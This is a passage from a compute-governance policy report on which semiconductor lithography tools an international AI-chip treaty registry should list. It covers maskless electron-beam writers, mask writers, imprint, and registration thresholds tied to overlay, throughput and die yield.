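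Multibeam's first customer was SkyWater, an American chipmaker that works for the US Department of Defense. The department paid $38 million to bring the technology into SkyWater's 45 nm process, according to *Skywater fab adopts e-beam lithography* (2020). The department often needs many different chips in small numbers, which suits a maskless machine. The first system arrived in July 2024. Business Wire lists early prototypes, chip marking and unusually large chips among its uses.

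In July 2026 Multibeam (2026) announced an order from National Tsing Hua University in Taiwan, for shipment in 2027. The same month, it signed a letter of intent with the US Department of Commerce for $140 million in research funding. The money is for advanced packaging, which NIST, the American standards agency, describes as stacking several chips and connecting them with thousands of wires. AI chips need this packaging to join processors to their memory, but a state that could do the packaging would still need another way to make the processors.

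Multibeam's machine would be easier to hide than a scanner. The company says it needs no special control of temperature, vibration or electromagnetic interference in the building. A single-chamber version takes up about 27 square metres, including servicing space. A state could run one well away from any declared fab, although the wafers would still have to go to a fab for etching and the other steps.

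### Xizhi's 8-nanometre lines

On August 13, 2025, a team from Zhejiang University in Hangzhou unveiled Xizhi, which it presented as China's first domestically developed commercial electron-beam lithography machine. The machine had already been tested at a customer's site, according to TrendForce's *China Unveiled its First Commercial Electron Beam Lithography Machine* (2025). Hangzhou Municipal Government's *EBL system marks leap in quantum technology* (2025) gives a precision of 0.6 nanometres and a linewidth of 8 nanometres, and mentions purchase talks with HiSilicon, Huawei's chip-design company.

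The Chinese electron-beam machine is meant for quantum chips and other early research, in which engineers keep changing their designs. Export controls had stopped leading Chinese institutions from buying comparable equipment abroad, according to Hangzhou Municipal Government's *China unveils first homegrown electron beam lithography machine* (2025).

Chinese media presented Xizhi as a way around ASML and American export controls. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* disagrees. It calls the machine a genuine step for Chinese research, but says that drawing a pattern point by point is far too slow for mass-producing AI chips. The city government that announced Xizhi was promoting a local project, and CSIS notes that Chinese local governments and universities have strong reasons to exaggerate, since good news helps them win recognition and money from Beijing.

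Still, the linewidth is believable, because Peking University's Japanese machine also draws 8-nanometre lines. The 0.6-nanometre figure is harder to interpret. It probably describes how accurately the machine positions its beam or measures its stage, not how well it aligns one layer with another. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *Electron Beam Direct Write Lithography System (EBL)* describes a machine that draws lines of 8 nanometres or less but has an overlay of 12 nanometres. Tsinghua's specification requires a stage position accurate to within 1 nanometre but allows an overlay of 15 nanometres. If Xizhi's overlay is similar, it would have difficulty aligning the layers of an advanced processor, even with unlimited time.

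Xizhi's beam current and throughput do not seem to be public. At 1 nanoampere, with the same dose and coverage as before, it would take 4.6 days to write one layer of one 8-square-centimetre AI chip. CSIS's conclusion would therefore hold even if every figure from Hangzhou were accurate.

### Writing with light

Other maskless machines draw with a laser or a programmable pattern of light, which is faster than an electron beam but much coarser. A 2026 draft prospectus on the Hong Kong stock exchange's website gives production linewidths of 50 micrometres down to 100 nanometres for direct-write lithography. It lists circuit boards, packaging, display panels and masks as the main uses. The laser writer in Shanghai Jiao Tong University's cleanroom resolves 600 nanometres.

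Even 100-nanometre lines are about five times as wide as the tightest wiring in a 7 nm process, so a registry could leave out these maskless optical writers. The exemption should depend on linewidth rather than the absence of a mask, because the resolution formula for scanners also applies to maskless optical tools, and someone could in principle build one with 193-nanometre light and a much better lens.

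### Helium atoms and X-rays

Lace Lithography, a Norwegian start-up founded in 2023, wants to pattern wafers with helium atoms. The atoms have no electric charge, so they don't repel each other as electrons do. The Next Web's *Lace raises $40M to replace chip-making light with helium atoms* (2026) gives the beam's width as about 0.1 nanometres and compares this with 13.5 nanometres for EUV light. The EUV figure is a wavelength, so the 0.1 is probably the wavelength of the atoms, which is a poor guide to how narrow a line Lace can make.

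Allred, Reeves and colleagues (2010) demonstrated the basic process in *Atom lithography with metastable helium*. They put helium atoms into a long-lived excited state, giving each enough energy to destroy molecules in a thin resist. A mesh shielded parts of the wafer, and etching then transferred the pattern to a layer of gold. Uncharged atoms are hard to steer with electric fields, and Lace also uses a kind of mask, according to RadioLocman's *Lace Lithography uses atoms to go beyond EUVL*. A registry with a "maskless" category could therefore misclassify Lace's machine.

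Lace has built prototypes and hopes to have a test tool in a pilot fab around 2029. *Lace snags €40M for beyond-EUV litho* (van Gerven, 2026) reports that sales are planned for the 2030s. The company presented research at a lithography conference in February 2026, but there seem to be no public figures for its overlay or throughput, and no report of a working chip.

Substrate, a start-up in San Francisco, uses a particle accelerator to make X-rays. It says its machine can rival ASML's most advanced ones, according to TrendForce's *U.S. Startup Substrate Unveils X-Ray Lithography to Rival ASML* (2025). The best public evidence is a set of images from October 2025, one of which shows irregularly placed vias, the vertical connections between a chip's layers, with their centres 30 nanometres apart. Tom's Hardware judged in *American startup Substrate promises 2nm class chipmaking with particle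 accelerators* that this would beat what ASML's standard EUV scanners can do in a single exposure, provided the images were laboratory results and not simulations.

Good images of small patterns don't show how many wafers the machine can expose, how many defects it leaves or how well it aligns layers. Hutcheson (2025), in *The Chip Insider®– Substrate X-Ray Lithography*, was scornful of the press coverage of Substrate, which had raised $100 million but had no product for sale. In June 2026 the AI Futures Project still called Substrate's approach speculative. No newer results seem to be public. Inversion Semiconductor is also pursuing X-ray lithography with a particle accelerator, according to *Inversion Semiconductor targets ASML with particle-accelerator X-ray lithography* (Li, 2026).

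Substrate would be awkward for a registry even though it is a well-publicized American company. It plans to build its own fabs around its machines, according to heise online's *Chip lithography with X-rays aims to challenge ASML and TSMC*. If it never sold a machine, other states would have to rely on Substrate and the US government for a count.

### What volume logic would require

The direct-write machines in use today make prototypes and small series, mark chips or help develop packaging. The table compares the published figures with those of the ASML scanner that the Shanghai immersion machine reportedly resembles:

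| Machine | Finest dense lines | Overlay | Wafers an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapper FLX-1200, 2017 | 42 nm | 15 nm | 0.7 |
| Multibeam, per chamber | 50 nm | Under 15 nm | 1 to 2 |
| Xizhi | 8 nm claimed, perhaps only for single lines | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| ASML NXT:1950i | About 38 nm | 3 nm | 175 |

With the dose and coverage used above, a direct-write machine would need a total current of about 1.7 milliamperes, or 1.7 million beams of 1 nanoampere each, to match the scanner's 175 wafers an hour. Alternatively, a fab could run 88 of Multibeam's chambers at two wafers an hour each. In two-chamber machines, they would take up about 1,400 square metres, and a determined state could find that much space. But their lines would still be too wide for a 7 nm chip, and their overlay errors would be several times too large.

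A state would do better to use the beams for a small part of the pattern, such as the cuts that some forms of multipatterning need. If the cuts covered 5 percent of the wafer instead of 50, a machine with a beam current of 10 microamperes could write them in about 6 minutes instead of 59, plus handling time. SecureFoundry already suggests combining layers from its machine with layers that a fab prints through masks. The beams would still have to place each cut within a few nanometres. No direct-write machine with a published throughput comes close to that accuracy, so overlay is the main specification to monitor.

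For direct-write machines, the registry should therefore record overlay, the number of beams and their total current. Inspectors could measure the current with a metal cup that catches the electrons, then use the formula to work out the shortest possible writing time for a given pattern. They wouldn't need a test mask, because they could bring the pattern as a file. An owner could turn the current down to get a lower rating, so inspectors would also have to examine the electron source to find out how much current it can deliver.

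If the treaty exempts slow machines, the limit should apply to the combined throughput of all the direct-write machines a state has. Otherwise a state could install 88 exempt chambers and match the throughput of a scanner without registering anything.

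## Mask writers and research electron-beam systems

A fab that prints through masks still depends on direct writing, because a machine must first draw the chip design from a computer file. Mask writers draw every mask a scanner uses and the masters from which nanoimprint templates are copied. According to Semiconductor Digest, laser writers typically draw most of the world's masks. The finest masks and the template masters need electron beams.

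A treaty that listed mask writers would also have to deal with the electron-beam machines in universities, because some of those machines can also write masks. The German manufacturer Vistec, for example, is supplying the University of Tokyo with a machine that can write both wafers and masks.

### From one beam to half a million

A single-beam mask writer shapes its beam into a small rectangle and writes the pattern one rectangle, or "shot", at a time. Advanced masks have curved outlines and tiny helper features, which take a very large number of shots.

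A multi-beam writer sends one wide beam through a plate with hundreds of thousands of holes. A chip below the plate switches each resulting beam on or off, and lenses shrink the whole array before it reaches the mask. The machine sweeps the mask spot by spot, so a complicated pattern takes no longer than a simple one. *Technological Evolution and Future Development Trends of Electron Beam Lithography* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a multi-beam writer can finish a complex mask for the 7 nm generation within 10 hours, while a single-beam writer may need more than 30. The difference is smaller for simpler masks, because the single-beam writer needs fewer shots to write them.

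Only two companies, IMS Nanofabrication of Austria and NuFlare of Japan, sell multi-beam mask writers on any scale:

| Model | Released | Beams | Published performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMS MBMW-101 | 2016 | 262,144 | Complex 7 nm masks in under 10 hours |
| IMS MBMW-301 | 2023 | About 590,000 | 2 nm EUV masks over ten times as fast as a single-beam writer |
| NuFlare MBM-3000 | 2023 | About 500,000 | Beams 12 nm wide, against 16 nm in the previous model |
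| NuFlare MBM-4000 | 2025 | 500,000 | Places patterns to within 1.1 nm |

The figures for the newest IMS machines come from *Electron Multibeam Mask Writing for Leading-Edge Chip Manufacturing* (2026) by Trojer, Löschner and Platzgummer, who work at the company. They name Intel, Micron, Samsung, SK hynix and TSMC as leading manufacturers that need such machines. The NuFlare figures come from *Recent progress of multi-beam mask writer MBM-3000* (2024) by Aibara, Matsumoto and colleagues, and PR Times' *Received Excellence Award at 'Semiconductor of the Year 2026'* (2026). A third company, JEOL of Japan, makes single-beam machines. It also agreed to supply the platform and stage for the MBMW-101, according to IMS Nanofabrication's *IMS and JEOL Partner to Provide World’s First Production Multi-Beam Mask Writer*.

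Nobody seems to have published the number of multi-beam writers in use. MarketPublishers' *Global Multi-beam Mask Writer Market Growth 2024-2030* puts IMS's market share at more than 75 percent but doesn't include a count of machines. Europe got its first multi-beam writer only in late 2024, in Dresden, according to Semiconductor Digest.

Sales figures give a rough upper limit on the number of multi-beam writers sold. Global Info Research (2026) values the whole market for electron-beam lithography machines and mask writers at $1.8 billion in 2025, and Guo and colleagues cite an earlier estimate from the same firm that industry accounts for about 91 percent of the market. If industry spent all of its share on multi-beam writers at $50 million each, a price assumed here for illustration, it would buy about 33 a year, or 330 in ten years. The real total is probably well below that, because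 the market used to be smaller and also includes single-beam machines. The market is still growing, though, and 88 percent of respondents to an industry survey by the eBeam Initiative (2025) expected purchases of multi-beam writers to increase.

### China's mask shops and its search for a writer

China buys most of its masks, and the machines to make them, from abroad. In a March 2026 reply to the Shanghai Stock Exchange, the Nanjing company Guanshi Technology put China's self-sufficiency at about 10 percent for chip masks overall and 3 percent for the most advanced. These figures may leave out much in-house production, since Guanshi also says SMIC's mask department makes most of the masks for SMIC's advanced chips.

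Guanshi is trying to move from coarser to finer masks. It received its first electron-beam mask writer in July 2024 and one for the 28 nm generation in December 2025. It did not name the makers, but says its core equipment comes mainly from the United States, Japan and Europe. Inspectors could therefore probably check both machines against supplier records.

No public report seems to describe a working Chinese multi-beam mask writer. A Chinese toolmaker says in its draft Hong Kong prospectus that it is one of only three domestic companies with direct-writing products for masks, but its machines write with light. A defence forum user, tokenanalyst, interprets a Chinese patent for a device that focuses many electron beams as describing a mask writer, but a patent is weak evidence that anyone has built the machine.

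According to Guo and colleagues, Chinese research on electron-beam lithography stalled for decades and restarted only in the last ten years. They say the country still lacks good high-voltage electron sources, precise columns, and electronics fast enough to steer the beam. They add that several Chinese organisations are working on the technology without publicising it, so the lack of an announcement is little reassurance. If one of them succeeds, its mask writers, like the Shanghai scanners, will have no outside supplier.

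### What a research machine can write

Research machines mostly use a single round beam, which draws finer lines than a mask writer but covers far less area. Scientists use them for quantum chips, photonic devices and biological sensors. The main makers include Raith of Germany and the Japanese companies JEOL, Elionix and Crestec, according to MarketPublishers. Guo and colleagues describe a 200-kilovolt JEOL machine at the University of Southampton that has drawn features below 5 nanometres. They also describe two newer models, the JEOL JBX-A9 and the Elionix Hayate, which are designed to combine precision with higher speed. In China, Beijing Jinjing sells the Pharos 310, which draws features under 15 nanometres and already has several users.

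The Tsinghua University specification suggests that such a machine could write nanoimprint masters for a fab quickly enough, but may not be accurate enough. A master covers 26 by 33 millimetres. With the dose and coverage used earlier for wafers, a beam of 1 nanoampere would need about five days to write one, which is no great obstacle because the fab can then copy it. However, the beam can reach only about a millimetre before the stage has to move, so the master would consist of more than 800 small fields, and the specification allows neighbouring fields to be misaligned by up to 15 nanometres. A template prints that error at full size, so lines 20 nanometres wide could nearly break at the joins.

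For a scanner's mask, the lens would shrink the same error to less than 4 nanometres on the wafer, but the area is 16 times as large. At 1 nanoampere, writing would take 79 days. At the machine's maximum of 100 nanoamperes, with spots 20 nanometres apart, the speed of the deflectors would be the limit, and the mask would take about two days, not much longer than on a single-beam mask writer. However, Tsinghua's specification allows the beam to drift by up to 30 nanometres in an hour, so the operator would have to keep stopping to recalibrate. A real mask would take longer and probably come out worse. It would also need inspection and repair equipment that few universities have.

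There seems to be no public count of research machines either. If the 9 percent of the market outside industry was all spent on research systems at an assumed $3 million each, makers would sell about 54 a year. At that rate, a 20-year working life would put roughly 1,100 in use. The market used to be smaller, so fewer would have been sold in earlier years and the true number could be several hundred.

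### Whether to list mask writers

Mask writers are good candidates for listing because they are few and expensive, and because optical lithography and nanoimprint both depend on them. Almost all the advanced ones come from two companies, so inspectors could check declarations against sales records. They could also compare IMS's figures with the number of stages JEOL had delivered to it. Service records would stay fairly current because the chip that switches the beams wears out, lasting about two and a half years or more on average in IMS's machines. If an owner hid a writer from its maker, it would eventually stop working because the owner could not get a replacement chip.

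The best reason to list mask writers may be that they could help inspectors find undeclared scanners. A hidden production line needs masks. If a state used three undeclared scanners to make a chip that a declared fab also made, it would need a second set of masks, because a mask can't be in two scanners at once. The order would pass through a mask shop, and inspectors might find it in the shop's job log.

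Inspectors would have to read the individual jobs, though. A 7 nm chip that takes 34 exposures without EUV needs about 34 masks, which would take about 340 hours to write on a multi-beam writer. That is only 4 percent of the hours in a year, and inspectors who looked only at total running time could easily mistake it for rewrites or maintenance.

The main argument against listing mask writers is that their number is a very poor guide to how many chips a state can make. A mask can last for more than 100,000 wafers. The 29 immersion scanners that China may have built by the end of 2027 would need over a month to print that many wafers, even if they all matched ASML's NXT:1950i. One multi-beam writer could replace the entire set of masks in about two weeks, so no plausible limit on writers would hold back production.

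A fab does not need a mask writer nearby, because a standard mask is a plate about 15 centimetres square and fits in a briefcase. A state could import masks, or write several sets before the treaty took effect and store them. Stored masks would limit the state to old designs, but an AI chip designed two years before it left the treaty would still be useful.

Less advanced chips also need good masks. IMS developed the MBMW-100 Flex, the model in Dresden, partly for such chips, and Semiconductor Digest reports that it writes complex masks in 7 to 12 hours instead of several days. Registering these machines would also affect companies that have nothing to do with AI.

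These objections are strong against limiting the number of mask writers but much weaker against recording where they are. A list of a few hundred machines with good supplier records would cost little and would give inspectors a right to visit the mask shops. It would also set a baseline before China has its own mask writers.

### Whether to list research machines

The reason to list research machines is that a state without a proper mask writer might use them instead. They can make prototypes, test structures and perhaps an occasional usable mask. An advanced laboratory could also build its own mask writer from a research machine, since the early electron-beam machines were developed from electron microscopes.

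However, if two inspectors spent one day a year with each of 1,000 machines, the visits would take 2,000 inspector-days, ten times the estimate for following Aishengna's 20 scanners from the plant to the fab. Most of the visits would be to people making sensors or qubits.

Chinese laboratories would have another reason to object, since officials in Washington and Tokyo could learn from an international list which laboratories had obtained foreign machines despite the export controls.

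The security benefit doesn't seem worth this. Even if ten research machines each produced a mask every two days, which is optimistic, they would only match the output of two multi-beam writers, with larger errors. A state that can import masks or hide old ones has easier options.

### Narrower rules

A treaty that listed only multi-beam writers would work well for EUV but would miss single-beam writers that could make masks for the Shanghai immersion scanners. The industry now writes EUV masks on multi-beam machines, as Glen Scheid told a panel reported in Semiconductor Engineering's *Luminary Panel Sees Multi-Beam Mask Writers And Curvilinear Masks Key To 193i*. At 30 hours a mask, a single-beam writer could produce the 34 masks for a 7 nm chip in about six weeks, and many of those masks are simpler and would take less time.

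A rule based on the number of beams would also cover the wrong machines. National Tsing Hua University ordered a Multibeam system with several electron columns, but the university wants it for academic research and joint projects with chipmakers, and its patterns are coarse.

Exempting every machine below a certain writing speed, with no other test, would require setting the limit within a narrow gap. On paper, the Tsinghua machine takes two days to write a mask, and a single-beam mask writer takes more than 30 hours. Resist techniques could make the two even harder to separate by speed. Guo and colleagues describe a method in which the beam draws only the outline of a shape and researchers peel off the unwanted resist, which can reduce the exposed area by a factor of 100,000. That saving would mostly disappear for the dense lines of a processor, because nearly all of the pattern is outline.

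Accuracy separates the classes better. NuFlare's newest writer places patterns to within 1.1 nanometres across a mask, while the Tsinghua specification allows errors of 15 nanometres. If a machine's class was unclear, the treaty could require its owner to write an agreed pattern over a full mask, and list the machine only if it met a limit on placement error and finished within a set time. Commercial single-beam writers would probably qualify and most research machines would not. Owners could deliberately underperform, as with test exposures on scanners, but a mask shop has to deliver accurate masks to its customers, and inspectors could measure those instead.

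Another option is to record advanced masks instead of tools. Masks bear more directly on the treaty's purpose, because each belongs to a particular chip. But the register would have far more entries. A writer that takes 10 hours per mask can make up to 876 a year, so 100 writers could add nearly 90,000 a year. Masks also contain the chip's design, which is why Guanshi expects chip designers to prefer independent mask shops that keep their designs away from the fab. To protect the design, inspectors could leave out the pattern and record only a number, the writer that drew the mask, its destination and the outline of the chip. The outline would help identify large AI chips, since one of the largest nearly fills the mask, while a phone processor appears on it several times. AI chips assembled from smaller pieces would be harder to identify.

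Mask records would be most useful as a supplement, kept at the mask shop and checked at the fab. Inspectors at the fab could pick a few masks or templates at random and ask which listed writer drew them. If no listed writer did, the mask might have come from a research machine, a secret writer or an old stockpile, and the fab would have to explain which. This would address the risk from research machines without sending inspectors to universities.

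### Evidence that would change the answer

The case for exempting research machines depends on a calculation from one purchase specification. A laboratory could test that calculation fairly cheaply by writing a full mask on a good research system, printing from it with an immersion scanner, and measuring the time taken, the placement errors and the defects. If the mask worked for a critical layer of a 7 nm chip, the more accurate research machines should go on the list. A similar trial with a nanoimprint master would show whether the joins between fields are as damaging as they appear.

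The most useful fact for deciding whether to list single-beam mask writers would be which machines SMIC used to make the masks for its 7 nm chips. If SMIC wrote them all on single-beam machines, a list of only multi-beam writers would be nearly useless for DUV. If it needed multi-beam writers for the hardest layers, that list would cover more than we would expect from the writing times.

IMS and NuFlare could settle how many mask writers there are by giving an inspectorate their delivery lists in confidence. If there are 150, inspectors could easily visit them all every year. If there are 600, inspectors might visit only the mask shops that supply advanced fabs and rely on service records for the rest.

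## Registration thresholds and how many chips could be made below them

If a treaty exempts some lithography tools, it has to specify how capable a tool can be before its owner must register it. Export controls already set such limits for scanners, imprint machines, direct writers and mask writers, so negotiators would probably start from them. But a registry that copied those limits would exclude the immersion scanners built in Shanghai and include most university electron-beam machines.

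### Where export controls draw the line

The main limits in the US control list are in entry 3B001.f, published in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations. A companion entry, 3B993.f, covers somewhat less capable tools, and the Federal Register (2024) gives its text as issued in December 2024. The European Commission's *EU list of dual use items (Annex 1)* (2025) contains many of the same figures. According to the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025), the EU list follows the December 2024 list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control group of more than forty states. The Netherlands adds its own limits in Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2025). CISTEC (2026), a Japanese centre for information on trade controls, reproduces Japan's limits.

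| Tool | What puts it on the list | Whose list |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner or stepper, wavelength under 193 nm | The wavelength alone | US, EU, Japan |
| Scanner or stepper, 193 nm or longer | Resolution of 45 nm or less, with K = 0.35 | EU, Japan |
| The same | Resolution of 45 nm or less, with K = 0.25, and overlay of 1.50 nm or less | US, EU |
| The same | The same resolution, and overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nm | US (3B993), Netherlands |
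| Imprint machine | Features of 45 nm or less | US, EU, Japan |
| The same | Overlay better than 1.5 nm, or in 3B993 up to 4.0 nm | US |
| Mask writer | Beam spot under 65 nm and placement error under 17 nm, or second-layer overlay under 23 nm | US, EU, Japan |
| Electron-beam direct writer | Beam of 15 nm or less, or overlay under 27 nm | US, EU |

The scanner overlay figures are for two layers printed on the same machine. Japan's ordinance also covers direct writers.

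K is the constant called k1 in the resolution formula for test exposures. An ASML immersion scanner with a lens aperture of 1.35 has a resolution of 50 nanometres if K is 0.35, which keeps it off the list, and 36 nanometres if K is 0.25, which puts it on the list if its overlay is good enough. With K at 0.35, a 193-nanometre scanner would need an aperture of 1.50 to meet the limit, but a lens working through water can't go much above 1.4. A treaty that adopted the higher constant would therefore exempt every 193-nanometre immersion scanner.

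Wassenaar published another list in December 2025 (University of Liège, *Chaudfontaine Newsletter*, 2025). But new limits are hard to agree because its members include Russia and decide by consensus, according to IAPS's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*. Some states have therefore acted on their own. The EU's limit of 1.50 nanometres was a Dutch national rule until November 2025. Japan's trade ministry (2024) revised some of its equipment limits in September 2024, partly to keep them in line with other countries' limits.

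States also differ on which destinations their rules cover. The American scanner limits in 3B001.f apply to exports to Macau and a group of countries that includes China. Japan's 2023 equipment controls apply to exports to any destination, according to CSIS's *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). A registry would need limits that apply to every member.

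### Why linewidth is a poor limit

ASML's NXT:1980Di scanner is good enough to make 7 nm chips, while Prinano's whole-wafer imprint machine aligns layers too poorly to make a processor and the Xizhi electron-beam machine is far too slow. A ranking by linewidth alone would still put both machines ahead of the scanner.

The overlay limits for scanners correct part of this, but governments set them to regulate trade. The NXT:1980Di, with a same-machine overlay of 1.6 nanometres, falls in the band between 1.50 and 2.40 nanometres. The older NXT:1950i, at about 3 nanometres, is outside both bands. Press reports suggest that the Shanghai scanner performs like the NXT:1950i, in which case it would also be outside them.

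The limits for direct writers are too broad for a registry. A machine qualifies if its beam is narrow enough or its overlay is good enough. The machine in Tsinghua University's purchase specification, with an overlay of 15 nanometres, would qualify, and hundreds of research machines probably would too. However, both lists define a direct writer by its electron beam, so they would not cover a machine that wrote with helium atoms. None of these limits is based on speed, and the lists refer to wafers per hour only for upgrades.

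Fedasiuk and Torres propose capability-based controls that would sort tools by aperture, overlay, wavelength and immersion. The controls would cover every buyer in China, not just listed companies, and would later extend to vital components. They argue that a tool's declared use is a poor guide to what it can make, citing SMIC's trial of a scanner that was designed for 28 nm chips but that the company is now using for 7 nm and possibly 5 nm chips.

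The American and European lists already use most of these measures, so the proposal would mainly change the limits and which buyers they cover. It also leaves out throughput, which Fedasiuk and Torres use to estimate that the roughly 90 immersion scanners China bought in 2024 could support several million wafers a year. A registry meant to address the number of AI chips would need to account for throughput too.

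### From wafers an hour to chips a year

Two formulas convert a tool's speed into chips:

wafers a year = wafers per hour × hours a year ÷ critical layers

chips a year = wafers a year × good dies per wafer

Suppose a tool runs for 7,000 hours a year (80 percent of the time) and a chip has 20 critical layers, the finest ones, which older scanners can't print. Suppose also that each wafer yields 30 good dies, the individual chips cut from it. About 60 of the largest AI dies fit on a 300 mm wafer, so this assumes that half are good.

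A direct writer that patterns one wafer an hour would then finish 350 wafers a year, or 10,500 dies. Four imprint stations with a combined speed of 100 wafers an hour would finish 35,000 wafers a year, or 1.05 million dies.

The American company xAI opened its Colossus training cluster in 2024 with 100,000 Nvidia chips, and newer clusters are larger. In theory, ten of the writers could supply a cluster the size of the original Colossus in a year, and the imprint stations could supply ten such clusters. Huawei's target for 2026 is 1.6 million logic dies, according to Fedasiuk and Torres, so the imprint stations would produce about two-thirds as many. Some accelerators contain two dies, so the same number of dies would make half as many of those.

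An unlisted immersion scanner would be just as serious. One scanner running at the NXT:1950i's 175 wafers an hour, with 34 exposures for a 7 nm chip, could pattern about 36,000 wafers a year, or 1.08 million dies. Scanners outside the export-control limits are therefore a bigger gap than slow writers.

All these figures are upper bounds on what a tool could contribute to a complete fab. Fedasiuk and Torres count more than 80 lithography steps in a 7 nm chip, so other scanners would have to print the remaining layers. Extra lithography would also not remove China's bottlenecks in memory and packaging.

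### What overlay and defects take away

Overlay errors can spoil a die at every layer. Suppose a die survives only if each layer lands within 5 nanometres of its proper place in both directions, a quarter of the width of a 20-nanometre line. If overlay figures are three-sigma values and the errors follow a bell curve, the share of dies that survive 20 layers falls steeply:

| Overlay | Dies that survive 20 layers |
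|---|---|
| 4 nm | 99% |
| 6 nm | 61% |
| 8 nm | 8% |
| 10 nm | 0.3% |
| 15 nm | Practically none |

This calculation overestimates the yield of tools with poor overlay because it assumes that the error in each layer is the same across a whole die. In reality the error varies across a large die, and every part has to line up. Even with this assumption, a writer with an overlay of 15 nanometres, the figure for Mapper's machine, would produce no usable dies from its 350 wafers.

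Defects matter more for imprint. At Canon's highest published defect rate on test wafers, 0.03 per square centimetre per layer, only 0.8 percent of 8-square-centimetre dies would survive 20 imprinted layers. That would cut the imprint stations' 1.05 million dies to about 8,600.

Changing one assumption at a time shows which of them matter most:

| Change from the base case | Writer, 1 wafer an hour | Imprint, 100 wafers an hour |
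|---|---|---|
| None | 10,500 | 1,050,000 |
| 3,500 hours a year instead of 7,000 | 5,250 | 525,000 |
| 12 good dies per wafer instead of 30 | 4,200 | 420,000 |
| 80 layers instead of 20 | 2,625 | 262,500 |
| Overlay of 8 nm | 850 | 85,000 |
| 0.03 defects per cm² on each layer | Not calculated | 8,600 |
| 0.003 defects per cm² on each layer | Not calculated | 650,000 |

Twelve good dies would be a yield of about 20 percent, the low end of what Fedasiuk and Torres report for SMIC's 5 nm process. Lower yield, fewer hours or more layers cut output by a factor of two to four. Overlay and defects can change output a hundredfold because their effects multiply from layer to layer.

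Die size matters almost as much as the defect rate. A designer could split the large chip into four dies of 2 square centimetres and join them in the package. With 0.03 defects per square centimetre, 30 percent of the small dies would survive 20 imprinted layers. The imprint stations could then supply enough small dies for about 316,000 large chips a year instead of 8,600, though joining the dies would take more packaging and cause some losses.

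### Judging the unregistered routes

Imprint is the only exempt method that could plausibly print all the critical layers of the chips for a large cluster. Current defect rates make this unlikely, but a tenfold improvement or a switch to smaller dies would solve most of that problem. Templates might still wear out too quickly. To imprint 20 layers on 35,000 wafers, a fab would use 350 templates if each lasted as long as Canon's slides suggest, or 14,000 if each lasted only as long as customers have reported. A state would find it hard to inspect 14,000 templates a year, and hard to hide that work.

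Slow electron-beam writers are much less worrying. The machines that pattern a wafer an hour are too inaccurate. A research machine that takes 41 days per layer, as calculated earlier, would complete about a third of a wafer a year, or 11 dies. A thousand of them would make only 11,000 dies a year, even if every layer lined up perfectly.

Mixed use is harder to judge, because a fab could use an exempt tool for just the one or two layers that are hardest to print with its scanners. Suppose a fab makes 7 nm chips with 34 immersion exposures, and its two tightest layers take four exposures each. Imprinting those two layers would cut the exposures to 26, so the same scanners could pattern 31 percent more wafers. But at Canon's highest defect rate, only 62 percent of large dies would survive the two imprints, and the fab would make 19 percent fewer chips. It would make as many chips as before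 at about 0.017 defects per square centimetre, or at a somewhat higher rate, because the exposures it dropped would also have caused some defects.

A fab whose scanners could manage two passes per layer but not four would gain much more from imprint, since its scanners could not make the chip alone. With imprint for the two tightest layers, one scanner as fast as the NXT:1950i could support about 870,000 large dies a year. That would require fewer than 14 imprinted wafers an hour, which a single imprint station could supply. A threshold of 50 wafers an hour for imprint machines would therefore miss the most useful machine. Imprint could make the first Shanghai scanners useful for AI chips sooner than their overlay alone suggests.

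A direct writer could be used in a similar way. If it wrote only two layers on each wafer, a speed of one wafer an hour would be enough for 3,500 wafers a year, or 105,000 dies. By the lenient test above, an overlay error of 15 nanometres would ruin 78 percent of those dies, and errors within each die would probably ruin nearly all the rest. An error of 5 nanometres would ruin about 1 percent. A new writer with 5-nanometre overlay would therefore matter even if it were no faster than Multibeam's machines.

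Mixed use would be easier to discover than a separate secret line if the registry covers the scanners, because inspectors would already be visiting the fab and could see an imprint machine on its floor. But if the treaty copied the 2.40-nanometre overlay limit, the registry would include neither the Shanghai scanner nor a sufficiently inaccurate imprint machine, and inspectors might have no reason to visit.

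### Limits that would suit a registry

These results suggest different limits for different tools:

| Tool | Suggested rule for registration |
|---|---|
| Projection tool under 193 nm | Always |
| Projection tool at 193 nm or longer | Resolution of 45 nm or less with K = 0.25, whatever the overlay |
| Imprint machine | Features of 45 nm or less and overlay of 10 nm or less, whatever the speed |
| Direct writer of any kind | Overlay of 10 nm or less, if the site's combined speed exceeds 0.1 wafers an hour |

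Scanners need no overlay limit because their aperture and wavelength are much harder to understate in a test exposure. The 10-nanometre limit for the other tools leaves some room for error, since by the lenient calculation only 0.3 percent of dies would survive 20 layers at that overlay. Mask writers need a separate limit on placement error. The 17-nanometre limit in export controls is too loose because it would not exclude a research machine like the one Tsinghua specified.

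The figure of 0.1 wafers an hour comes from running the formulas backwards. If members are willing to tolerate about 1,000 unregistered dies a year, or 1 percent of the original Colossus, the speed limit is:

1,000 × 20 ÷ (7,000 × 30) = 0.095 wafers an hour

A state that used its writers for only two critical layers could make ten times as many dies at the same speed. Members worried about this mixed use could lower the limit to 0.01.

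### Many small tools

The limit for direct writers applies to a site's combined speed so that a state can't stay exempt by buying many slow machines. Twenty writers at 0.09 wafers an hour could together pattern 1.8 wafers an hour, or 18,900 dies a year, but the site would have to register all 20 because their combined speed is above the limit of 0.1 wafers an hour.

The total should cover the machines' output at full speed, since their owner could leave them idle until inspectors had gone. Universities would rarely be affected. The research machine that takes 41 days per layer processes about 0.001 wafers an hour, so a campus would need about a hundred of them to reach the limit, and most have too large an overlay error to count anyway.

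A state could respond by spreading its writers over many sites. A hundred sites running at 0.1 wafers an hour each could pattern enough wafers for 105,000 dies a year. But each wafer has to return to a fab for etching and other steps after every layer, so 20 critical layers would mean 20 trips. The treaty could define a site as all the tools that pattern wafers for the same fab, wherever they are. Inspectors could then look for part-finished wafers leaving the fab and coming back.

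This definition would fail if the fab itself were secret. As a further check, each state could report the combined speed of its exempt writers without listing every machine. If the total rose from 0.5 to 5 wafers an hour in two years, inspectors would have reason to ask who had bought so many writers and why. They could compare the total with sales records for imported writers, but for home-built ones they would depend on the state's own count.

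### Upgrades after registration

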